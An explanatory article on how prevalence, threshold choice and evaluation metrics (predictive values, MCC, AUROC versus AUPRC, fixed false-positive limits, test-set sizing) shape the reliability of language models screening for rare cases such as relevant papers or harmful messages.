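# Threshold choice, calibration and abstention when language models screen for rare cases

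## What does a flag mean when only one case in a hundred is positive?

Screening sorts a large collection to find the few cases that deserve a closer look. Guan and Yin (2026) explain in *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* that screening identifies people who may benefit from further assessment, while a diagnosis establishes a disorder through an appropriate clinical assessment. A screening result is provisional, and someone should check it.

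Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of this sorting. How reliable the results are depends on how often the model errs, how rare the cases being sought are, where its operators set the cut-off for a flag, and whether the model can pass doubtful cases to a person. Rarity comes first because it changes how to interpret the other numbers.

### A language model as a classifier

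A language model can act as a classifier, assigning items to classes, without any training on labelled examples. It needs a written instruction, called a prompt, that contains the task, the criteria and the record, and specifies an answer format that another program can read. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) used this method to screen papers for systematic reviews, which gather and weigh the published research on a question. They gave their models the task, the review's eligibility criteria and a paper's title and abstract, and the models returned the paper's identifier with a yes or a no. The prompt in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tells the model to reason through each criterion before writing INCLUDE or EXCLUDE on the last line, and to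 answer INCLUDE if doubt remains.

Other prompts ask for a number. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models a short description of a student's questionnaire results and asked for a label, the evidence, and the probability that the student would screen positive on a depression scale. Such a number is called a score, and it is higher when the model treats a case as more likely to be positive. The threshold is the lowest score that gets a case flagged, and Yang and colleagues first set it at 0.5.

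Screening papers for systematic reviews is the best-studied use. People take about 89 seconds to screen one paper, according to *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, 2026). *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites field data with a median of 2,928 records per review, of which about 1% end up in the finished review.

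Healthcare Brew (2026) reported on a test in which ChatGPT advised imaginary patients on how urgently they needed care, based on descriptions of their symptoms. ChatGPT sent nobody without an emergency to the emergency room, but it told 64% of the nonurgent patients to do things like book a doctor's appointment when they only needed rest. The false alarm rate was therefore zero or 64%, depending on which advice counts as a flag. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people normally talk to ChatGPT about their health.

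The third use is moderating messages, where positive cases are much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% point to a possible emergency involving psychosis or mania.

### The four outcomes

Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 records are positive, meaning that they truly have the property someone is looking for, and the other 99,000 are negative. The prevalence, or share of positives, is 1%. Suppose also that a model flags 90% of the positives and correctly leaves 95% of the negatives unflagged. Each record then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it is positive and whether the model flagged it.

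| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 900 (true flags) | 100 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Negative | 4,950 (false flags) | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The rates that people usually quote for a model are calculated along the rows. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of positives that the model flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Specificity is the share of negatives that it leaves unflagged, here 94,050 of 99,000, or 95%. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, or 5%.

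Someone holding a flagged record can't use those rates directly, because each rate applies to records with a given true status, and that status is what the person wants to know. The useful figures are calculated down the columns. The positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged records that are truly positive: 900 of 5,850, about 15%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged records that are truly negative: 94,050 of 94,150, about 99.9%.

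When one case in a hundred is positive, about 85% of the flags are wrong from a model that catches 90% of positives and correctly clears 95% of negatives. Among 100,000 cases, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 positives and 4,950 of the 99,000 negatives.

### From error rates to predictive values

The table gives the answer for one prevalence. For any other, write π for the prevalence, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. A record drawn at random is positive and flagged with probability Se × π. It is negative and flagged with probability (1 − Sp) × (1 − π). A flag can arise in no other way, so the chance that a flagged record is positive is

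PPV = (Se × π) / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π))

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The same reasoning for unflagged records gives

NPV = (Sp × (1 − π)) / (Sp × (1 − π) + (1 − Se) × π)

At 1% prevalence the positive predictive value is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4%, as before. Here is the same model, with the same 90% and 95%, on three collections of 100,000 records:

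| Prevalence | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4% | 99.89% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 99.99% |

This model's flags are almost always wrong on the collection where positives are rarest, but anyone who tested it on a sample with equal numbers of positives and negatives would conclude that they are almost always right.

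*Diagnostic tests 2* (Altman and Bland, 1994), a short note for medical readers, gives the formulas for positive and negative predictive value, using a liver scan as the example. In the original study, three quarters of the patients had an abnormal liver, and the scan's positive predictive value was 88%, meaning that 88% of patients with an abnormal scan had an abnormal liver. At a prevalence of one quarter, the same scan's positive predictive value would be 45%.

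The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Guan and Yin caution that in practice they may not, because a different population can have a different mix of easy and hard cases.

The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. It measures how many times more likely the model is to flag a positive case than a negative one. For the running example it is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. Multiplying the odds before a flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. At 1% prevalence the odds are 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to 18 to 99, which is again a probability of 15.4%. Prevalence changes the starting odds but not the likelihood ratio.

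Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, starts from a target positive predictive value and works out how strong a flag must be to reach it. For at least half the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − π) / π, where π is the prevalence. That is 99 at 1% prevalence and 999 at 0.1%. The paper is about the tools that American courts use to predict violent re-arrest before trial. At a 3% re-arrest rate, such a tool would need a ratio of about 32, but the published evidence puts existing tools between 2 and 6.

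In the running example at 0.1% prevalence, with sensitivity at 90%, the false positive rate has to fall to 0.90 / 999, or about 0.09%, for a flag to be right half the time. The model finds 90 of the 100 positives, so it can make at most 90 false flags among the 99,900 negatives. It currently makes 4,995, about 55 times that number.

At 1% prevalence, reducing the false positive rate raises the positive predictive value much more than improving sensitivity does, because nearly all cases are negative. Catching every positive at the same false positive rate would raise it only from 15.4% to 16.8%, while halving the false positive rate at the original sensitivity would raise it to 26.7%.

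### Real models at low prevalence

Measured results show the same pattern. Kataoka and colleagues ran a Gemini model over five public sets of papers in which 0.5% to 2.0% were relevant. The model found 94% to 100% of the relevant papers (sensitivity), but only 2% to 15% of the papers it flagged were relevant (precision).

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested language models on a newer task, spotting fabricated references in scientific papers. They take 2% as a realistic share of fabricated references. At that rate, about 16% of the flags from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the independent tools, would be correct. It catches fewer than half of the fabrications but wrongly flags only 5% of the genuine references. GPT-5.1 catches 84% of the fabrications but wrongly flags 41% of the genuine references, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct. On the benchmark itself, where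 more than half of the references are fabricated, the same two rates give GPT-5.1 a precision of roughly 70%, so someone who saw only that figure would expect far more of its flags to be correct than would be the case at 2%.

Medical examples cover a wider range of prevalence. The 2025 meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* found likelihood ratios of about 6 to 10 for algorithms that predict suicidal behaviour. In the general population, where 0.01% of people die by suicide each year, this means that 0.06% to 0.10% of flags for suicide are right. Among people who have left hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 2% die by suicide within a year, and 11% to 17% of flags are right. In the same group, 16% harm themselves again within a year, and more than half of the flags for repeated self-harm are right.

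Message moderation is near the bad end of that range. If 0.05% of messages are real cases, as OpenAI estimates, the running example's model would raise about 112 flags for every real case it caught. OpenAI also notes that even a highly accurate test for a one-in-10,000 disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A model with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In the running example, a flagged record is 15 times as likely to be positive as a record drawn at random, and the 5,850 flagged records contain 900 of the 1,000 positives. At 89 seconds each, a person would need almost 2,500 hours to screen the whole collection and about 145 hours to screen the flagged part. That saving is worthwhile for a reviewer who would otherwise read everything, provided that losing 100 relevant papers is acceptable. But a 15% chance of being positive is a poor basis for action, such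 as rejecting someone's paper, without a second look. Kim and colleagues point out that a flag on a reference amounts to an accusation against a named author, and they want human review of every one.

### Why a "no" is nearly always right

The negative predictive value, by contrast, rises as positives become rarer. In the three collections above, it went from 90.5% to 99.99% with the same model. Most of that improvement comes from the lower prevalence. If 99% of records are negative, any record has a 99% probability of being negative before screening. A program that flags nothing, or flags records at random, therefore has a negative predictive value of 99%.

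Rogers, McCall and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to improve disease screening among American Indians*, trained several conventional machine-learning models to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs, which about 4% of their participants had. One model, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), detected none of the cases, so its sensitivity was zero. Its negative predictive value and its accuracy, the share of all its classifications that were correct, were both 96%.

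The sensible comparison is between the risk after a "no" and the risk before it. In the running example, the risk falls from 1% to 0.11% after a "no", so the answer is informative. Ashish and Turner (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Remote Questionnaire and Speech Measures*, used questionnaires and recorded speech to identify people with a reported diagnosis of cognitive impairment, who made up 7.9% of their sample. The negative predictive value was 98.6%, so the risk after a "no" was 1.4%, a bit less than a fifth of the original risk. For the random forest, the risk was 4% both before and after a "no".

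Even when a model's "no" is informative, the model may still miss many of the positive cases. *Is Large Language Model-Assisted Citation Screening Feasible in a Scoping Review* (Ito, Ikehara and colleagues, 2025) compared three OpenAI models on papers about delirium in cancer patients. GPT-4 Turbo found 43% of the papers that human screeners had passed on title and abstract, yet its negative predictive value still rounded to 1.00. The paper interprets the high values across all three models as a sign of "strong reliability" in excluding irrelevant studies, which is too generous to a model that missed more than half of the papers it was looking for. The newer model o1 found all of them, but its positive predictive value was 0.05.

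GPT-4 Turbo missed none of the papers that still counted as relevant after full-text review. But the published rates fit a collection with seven relevant papers at the first stage and only one at the second, so this result is probably based on a single paper.

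## Which measures show that a screening model fails?

Sensitivity and positive predictive value together describe a screening model fairly well, but someone ranking several models usually wants one number. There are many ways to combine the four cells of the confusion matrix into a single measure. Most of these measures change with prevalence, and a model that finds no cases can score highest on one of them, accuracy.

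### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Accuracy, the share of correct classifications, is 95% for the running example's model and 99% for a program that answers "no" to every record. The formula explains why the useless program wins:

Accuracy = Se × π + Sp × (1 − π)

At 1% prevalence, accuracy depends almost entirely on specificity. If specificity stayed the same and the model's sensitivity fell from 90% to zero, accuracy would fall by 0.9 percentage points.

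A model that finds no relevant papers can have higher accuracy than one that finds some. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a published test of 18 language models that had screened papers for three biomedical reviews. In one review, 172 of about 4,500 papers were relevant. Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, rejected every paper and had an accuracy of 96.17%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, found 82 of the relevant papers but wrongly flagged 281 others, and its accuracy was 91.80%.

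Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The always-"no" program gets 50%, the same as random guessing, and the running example's model gets 92.5% at any prevalence. Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that balanced accuracy, also called macro recall, stays the same when the class sizes change.

Because balanced accuracy does not change with prevalence, it is still 92.5% at 0.1% prevalence, where fewer than 2% of the model's flags are right. Among 100,000 cases at 1% prevalence, finding one more positive raises sensitivity by 1/1,000, while one more false flag lowers specificity by 1/99,000. Picking models by balanced accuracy therefore treats one miss as equal to 99 false flags, and at 0.1% prevalence as equal to 999. Holzmann and Klar (2024) point out in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* that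 the rule that maximises balanced accuracy flags every case whose features are more common among positives than among negatives, however rare the positives are. They consider this undesirable in most applications.

### F-scores and the Matthews correlation coefficient

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. Write TP for true flags, FN for misses, FP for false flags and TN for negatives left unflagged. Then

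F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

True negatives don't appear in it, so a huge pile of easy negatives can't inflate the score. F2 is a variant that favours recall:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

Here a miss weighs four times as much as a false flag.

The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four cells. It is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the model's decisions, and it runs from −1 to 1, with values near zero for guessing:

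MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The table gives each measure for the running example's model, with sensitivity fixed at 90% and specificity at 95%. The last row gives a weighted version of MCC that Madeyski and colleagues propose.

| Measure | 50% prevalence | 1% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence | Always "no", 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
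| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0 |
| F2 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.12 | undefined |
| Weighted MCC (10 to 1) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.36 | undefined |

Madeyski and colleagues call MCC unbiased and reasonably robust to imbalanced data. Others choose it for similar reasons. One justification Opitz collected from published papers is that MCC offers "balanced measurement when the classes are of very different sizes".

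A model that finds no relevant papers can't get a good Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Gemma 7B, which flagged nothing, has no MCC because the formula divides by zero. In the same review, Mistral Nemo flagged three papers, all irrelevant, and had an accuracy of 96.11% but an MCC of −0.005. However, MCC also depends heavily on prevalence. A model whose error rates stay the same scores 0.85 at 50% prevalence and 0.36 at 1%.

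Rewriting the formula shows where the drop comes from. With γ for the share of records that the model flags,

MCC = (Se + Sp − 1) × √(π(1 − π) / (γ(1 − γ)))

In the running example, Se + Sp − 1 is 0.85 at every prevalence. At 50% prevalence the model flags 47.5% of records, close to the share that are positive, so the square root in the formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient is close to 1. At 1% prevalence the model still flags 5.85% of records, about 85% of them falsely, and the square root falls to 0.42.

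Madeyski and colleagues recommend MCC for comparing models across reviews. Based on 183 measured results, they class values below 0.21 as small, values up to 0.38 as medium and higher values as large. The MCC of the running example's model would be small at 0.1% prevalence, medium at 1% and large at 50%. Reviews differ widely in what share of their candidate papers are relevant, so a model's band depends partly on the review.

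MCC is also a problem within a single collection. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) splits it in much the same way and objects that the square root grows as a model's decisions become more lopsided. Of two models with the same Se + Sp − 1, the one with the more lopsided decisions gets the higher MCC, even if its decisions are no better. The paper recommends expected cost instead, which is the average cost per case once someone has assigned a cost to each kind of error.

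Holzmann and Klar simulated 100,000 cases in which the scores of positives and negatives each followed a bell-shaped distribution. They lowered the prevalence in steps and found the threshold with the highest MCC each time. That threshold caught 76.7% of positives at 30% prevalence but 31.5% at 1%, although the positives were no harder to recognise. Tuning the threshold for F1.5, an F-score that favours recall, did somewhat better, but recall still fell from 87.1% to 42.9%.

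The proposed remedy adds a constant inside the square root in MCC's denominator, which reduces the reward for flagging very few cases. With the constant at 0.1, the best threshold by this measure caught 70.4% of positives at 1% prevalence. But based on the published rates, only about 9% of the cases it flagged would be true positives, compared with roughly a third at the threshold chosen by ordinary MCC. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a missed case is, which neither version of MCC takes into account.

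### Putting a price on a miss

Madeyski and colleagues use a weighted Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which multiplies the numbers of relevant papers found and missed by a weight, w, before applying the usual formula. Their default weight is 10, so a relevant paper counts as much as ten irrelevant ones. In a review with 172 relevant papers, Llama 3.1 8B had the same unweighted MCC, 0.29, as a larger Llama model that found only 47 of them but made fewer false flags. The weighted MCC was 0.48 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for the larger model.

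They then applied the measure to a benchmark of nine language models and 24 software engineering reviews. The benchmark's most striking case is a review with 9,695 candidate papers, 515 of them relevant. "Evidence lost" is the share of relevant papers that the model rejected, or one minus recall.

| Model | Relevant papers found | False flags | Evidence lost | Accuracy | MCC | Weighted MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
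| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 213 | 63.3% | 94.4% | 0.387 | 0.466 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 331 | 43.9% | 94.3% | 0.481 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4o | 485 | 1,743 | 5.8% | 81.7% | 0.401 | 0.724 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 505 | 7,598 | 1.9% | 21.5% | 0.093 | 0.228 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, GPT-4.1 mini had the highest Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), and GPT-4o had the highest weighted MCC. Rejecting all 9,695 papers would have been 94.7% accurate, which is more accurate than any of the models.

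GPT-4.1 mini beats GPT-4o on MCC because of the square-root factor. Its Se + Sp − 1 is 0.53, well below GPT-4o's 0.75. But it flagged 6% of the papers, close to the 5% that were relevant, so its square-root factor is 0.92. GPT-4o flagged 23%, so its factor is 0.53.

GPT-4o also has the highest balanced accuracy and the highest F2 of the four models in the table. The case for choosing it therefore doesn't rest on one new formula. Any measure that counts a miss as several times worse than a false flag is likely to lead to the same choice. Nor does it need a weight as high as 10. MCC and weighted MCC disagreed about the best model in 12 of the 22 reviews where MCC could be worked out, and in those 12 the weight at which the order flipped had a median of 2.7 and never exceeded 6.4. Madeyski and colleagues admit that they have no independent rationale for 10 to 1, and they advise asking the people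 who commissioned a review. (Net benefit, a measure from medical statistics, uses a similar exchange rate.)

Weighted MCC still depends on prevalence, a weakness that they don't discuss. Weighting every positive by ten gives the same score as ordinary MCC on a collection with ten times as many positives. For the running example, that collection has 10,000 positives and 99,000 negatives, and the score is 0.73. At 0.1% prevalence the weighted score falls to 0.36, the same as ordinary MCC at 1%. Weighted MCC is useful for choosing between models on one collection, but it is no better than ordinary MCC for comparing results across collections.

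It also undermines their advice to read a weighted score above the plain one as a sign of unusually high recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.387 to 0.466 with weighting, although the model found only 37% of the relevant papers. The score rose mostly because relevant papers are rare.

### AUROC against AUPRC

All the measures so far describe a model at one threshold. If the model gives scores, users can move the threshold and get a different table each time. Two popular measures summarise all of these tables at once. Both measure discrimination, which is how well the scores rank positives above negatives.

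The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and AUPRC is the area under it.

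Prevalence doesn't affect AUROC, because each rate on the ROC curve is calculated within a single class, but it changes AUPRC through precision. Random scores get an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which is 0.01 in the running example.

A model can have a high AUROC and a very poor positive predictive value. Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, gives a formula for the case where the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width. By that formula, a model that reaches 90% sensitivity at a 5% false positive rate has an AUROC of about 0.98. At 1% prevalence, 85% of its flags at that threshold are false positives.

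In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) used simulated examples to argue for precision-recall curves. They compared two models with the same AUROC of 0.8, only one of which ranked many positives at the very top. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the other model found half of the positives with 160 false flags. With the same 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, it made 1,600 false flags, and precision fell from about 75% to 25%. Adding negatives left the ROC curves unchanged but lowered the precision-recall curves, which also showed which model was better at the top of the list.

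They found a similar effect in real tools that search genomes for microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate genes. On a test set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC of the five tools (0.886) but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC (0.772) but about twice the AUPRC (0.106).

Many researchers took from work of this sort the rule that AUPRC is the better measure whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that repeat the rule, and argue that it is wrong. Their proof starts by writing both areas in terms of the false positive rate. Let t be the score of a positive case, FPR(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and F(t) the share of all cases with scores above t. Averaging over all the positives,

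AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of FPR(t) / F(t)

Apart from the constant (1 − π), the formulas differ only in the division by F(t), the share of records flagged at threshold t. Dividing by F(t) multiplies the false positive rate by about 17 at a threshold that flags 5.85% of records, and by 200 at one that flags 0.5%. AUPRC therefore depends mostly on mistakes among the highest-scoring records.

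Their second theorem is about swapping a negative with the positive ranked just below it. The swap raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more near the top. For example, if the pair holds first and second place, the swap raises precision at that positive from 50% to 100%. If the positive is the 500th to appear and moves from place 1,001 to place 1,000, precision there rises from 49.95% to 50%.

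McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which mistakes matter. AUPRC suits tasks where false alarms are expensive and only the top of the list will get attention, as when a laboratory picks molecules for costly experiments. For tasks where misses do serious harm, such as early cancer screening, they recommend AUROC, however rare the disease, because the cases likely to be missed have low scores and AUPRC gives these the least weight.

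They also object that AUPRC can be unfair to groups in which positives are rare. If positives are much rarer in one group than in another, and the scores for the low-prevalence group match its true frequencies, the single correction that raises AUPRC most will almost always be in the group where positives are common. In a simulation with prevalences of 5% and 1%, choosing among random changes by AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group, while choosing by AUROC improved both. On four real datasets the effect was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences.

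The two sides disagree less than it seems. Saito and Rehmsmeier discuss only how to judge a finished model, and they mainly recommend looking at its precision-recall curve. McDermott and colleagues mostly discuss how to choose between models, where only the order of the AUROC values counts, so it doesn't matter that they look flatteringly high. They don't dispute that a precision-recall curve is informative about a model in use.

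Beam also compares how well AUROC and AUPRC distinguish two models of similar quality on a limited test set. In simulations with 10,000 cases, AUROC usually did better. AUPRC did better only for excellent models, with an AUROC of 0.95, at prevalences of 20% or less. Beam suggests that someone who cares about AUPRC may still do best to use AUROC to search for a model and then report that model's AUPRC.

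Neither the area under the ROC curve nor AUPRC suits a screening task with a limited number of readers. In the running example, a false positive rate above 20% means more than 19,800 false flags. Thresholds that loose are unusable for most teams, yet they cover four fifths of the width of the ROC curve. AUPRC has the opposite problem when misses are serious, because it gives most weight to the first few records on the list.

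### Detection at a fixed false positive rate

A more direct approach is to decide how many false flags the readers can handle, set each model's threshold to stay within that limit, and compare how many positives each model catches. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) did this in *Iris Content Guard* for models that look for harmful content in conversations with AI assistants. Iris is a classifier from the company Reflection, and the benchmark was the company's own set of 3,195 user requests, 46% of which were harmful.

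Iris and the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had nearly the same F1 score, at 88.8% and 88.5%. But when Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the safe requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a threshold strict enough to meet the limit also excluded many real violations.

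In the running example of 1,000 harmful requests among 100,000, each model would raise up to 4,950 false flags at this limit. Iris would find 786 of the harmful requests and DeepSeek 466. The F1 scores don't reflect this gap because they were measured at each model's default setting, where Iris flagged 11.6% of safe requests and DeepSeek 8.6%. The published figures imply that Iris caught about 91% of harmful requests at its default setting and DeepSeek about 87%. With 1% of requests harmful, those rates would give an F1 of about 0.14 for Iris and 0.17 for DeepSeek, reversing the models' order.

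The result depends heavily on the limit. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag 10% of safe requests, Iris caught 88.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek 87.3%, so a gap of 32 points shrank to about one. A team therefore needs to base the limit on how many flagged requests it can read, and a limit of 5% is generous when positives are rare. In the running example, where prevalence is 0.1%, the limit must be about 0.09% for half of the flags to be right. A model held to that limit could flag only one of the Iris benchmark's 1,716 safe requests.

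## How should a test set be built when positives are rare?

A limit of one false flag in 1,716 safe requests is hard to test on a set of that size, because one more false flag doubles the measured rate and one fewer cuts it to zero. Sensitivity is also hard to measure when a test set has few positives. It is the share of positives that the model catches, so a test set with ten positives measures it no better with 100,000 negatives than with 100.

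In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) show that if testers label N records at random and the prevalence is π, the variance of the measured recall G is G(1 − G) / (N × π). The variance of the measured accuracy A is only A(1 − A) / N. For the running example's model, estimating recall (sensitivity) to within five percentage points either way would take about 140 positives. At 1% prevalence, testers would have to label about 14,000 random records to find that many. Estimating accuracy as precisely would take about 70 labels.

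### How many cases without an error are enough?

Testers often want to support a claim such as "this model finds at least 95% of positives". Suppose that a model misses none of n positives. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. Testers who want 95% confidence rule out every miss rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest miss rate left is

U = 1 − α^(1/n)

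where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. This is the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, for the case of no errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) turns it round to give the number of flawless cases that a claim needs:

n ≥ log α / log(1 − U)

To show a miss rate of at most 5%, a model has to find 59 out of 59 positives. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 5,900 records contains 59 positives on average, and a person would need about 146 hours to label the sample at 89 seconds per record. The number of positives varies from sample to sample, so testers who want a 95% chance of getting at least 59 should plan to label about 7,300 records.

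The rule of three approximates the same bound, U, as 3/n when n is more than about 30, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Finding no errors in 300 cases therefore supports an error rate below 1%, and finding none in 3,000 supports a rate below 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to tests that try to provoke harmful output from AI models. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the full formula over the shortcut because it works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, for example, the 3 becomes 4.6.

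The same arithmetic applies to false flags. Verifying a false positive rate of at most 0.1% takes 2,995 negatives with no false flags. Negatives are easy to find at 1% prevalence, since nearly every randomly sampled record is one.

A perfect score on a small test set is weak evidence of high sensitivity. In Ito and colleagues' comparison of three OpenAI models, o1 found every relevant paper, but there were probably only seven. Finding all seven supports only a sensitivity of at least 65%.

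A test that allows no misses also often fails good models. A model with a true sensitivity of 98% has only a 30% chance of finding all 59 positives. Testers can allow one miss if they collect 93 positives, which raises that model's chance of passing to 44%. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports the equivalent sample sizes for a 99% success rate as 299 cases with no failures, or 473 with at most one. Testers have to decide how many misses to allow before they see the results, because otherwise they could keep adding cases until the model passed.

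All these numbers depend on the cases being independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* warns against counting invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials, because a model that misreads one will probably misread the others. Ten harmful messages from the same user, or ten relevant papers from the same review, likewise provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

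### Enriched test sets

Testers who can't collect 6,000 labels usually gather positives some other way, for instance from finished reviews or past incident reports, and add a manageable number of negatives. This produces an enriched test set, where positives are more common than in real use. Sensitivity and specificity carry over to real use if the positives are a fair sample of all positives and the negatives a fair sample of all negatives. That condition is easy to break, for example by using incident reports, which contain only the incidents that somebody noticed. A model will probably do better on those than on unnoticed ones.

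Precision, F1 and accuracy on a test set with a higher share of positives differ from their values on the full collection, even when each class is sampled at random. If the test set contains all 1,000 positives from the running example and 2,000 random negatives, the model flags 900 of the positives and 100 of the negatives, so its precision is 90% and its F1 is 0.90. On the full collection, its precision is 15.4% and its F1 is 0.26.

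Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested language models on a set where positives were rare and on one where they were much more common. They reran the searches behind 23 systematic reviews of medical research published by Cochrane and got 119,695 records, of which the reviews had included only 271 (0.23%). To choose prompts, they built a development set of 800 records, with all 271 relevant papers and 23 irrelevant ones from each review. They call this set balanced, although only about a third of it is positive.

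| Model | Set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Development | 100% | 39.3% | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Full | 100% | 41.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o | Development | 91.1% | 89.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | Full | 90.4% | 94.9% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Development | 81.9% | 96.6% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Full | 82.3% | 98.2% | 9.6% |

Sanghera and colleagues also combined models in pairs. A parallel pair includes a paper if either model selects it, and a series pair only if both do. The study's abstract reports that pairs with perfect sensitivity reached a precision of 0.458 on the development set, "decreasing to 0.1450" on the full set, but these figures come from different pairs. The pair with a precision of 0.145, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in series, found only 69% of the relevant papers. The pairs that still found every relevant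 paper on the full set had a precision of about 0.004, so precision at perfect sensitivity fell more than a hundredfold. The best of these pairs still correctly excluded 42% of the records, which nobody would have had to read.

Reweighting restores the measures that enrichment distorts. If positives make up a share p of the test set and a share π of the real collection, testers multiply the counts of true flags and misses by π/p, and the counts for negatives by (1 − π)/(1 − p). Precision becomes

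Precision = (TP × π/p) / (TP × π/p + FP × (1 − π)/(1 − p))

In the enriched version of the running example, p is one third and π is 1%. Each negative therefore counts 49.5 times as much as a positive, so the 100 false flags count as 4,950 and precision is again 15.4%. More generally, each record's weight is one divided by its chance of getting into the test set.

Weights that are too simple can make the precision estimate wrong. Applying the formula to Sanghera and colleagues' development set predicts a precision of 1.9% for GPT-4o and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the full set, about half of what they achieved. Both models' false positive rates were about twice as high on the development set as on the full set. One likely reason is that every review supplied 23 negatives, whether its search had returned 189 records or 20,319, so negatives from small reviews counted for far too much. Weighting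 each negative by the size of its review would have corrected for that.

Reweighting also makes the results noisier. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 records are positive, and a test set includes all of them plus 200 negatives. Each negative now stands for about 500 records. If the model flags 90 positives and no negatives, its estimated precision is 100%. One false flag would reduce it to about 15%.

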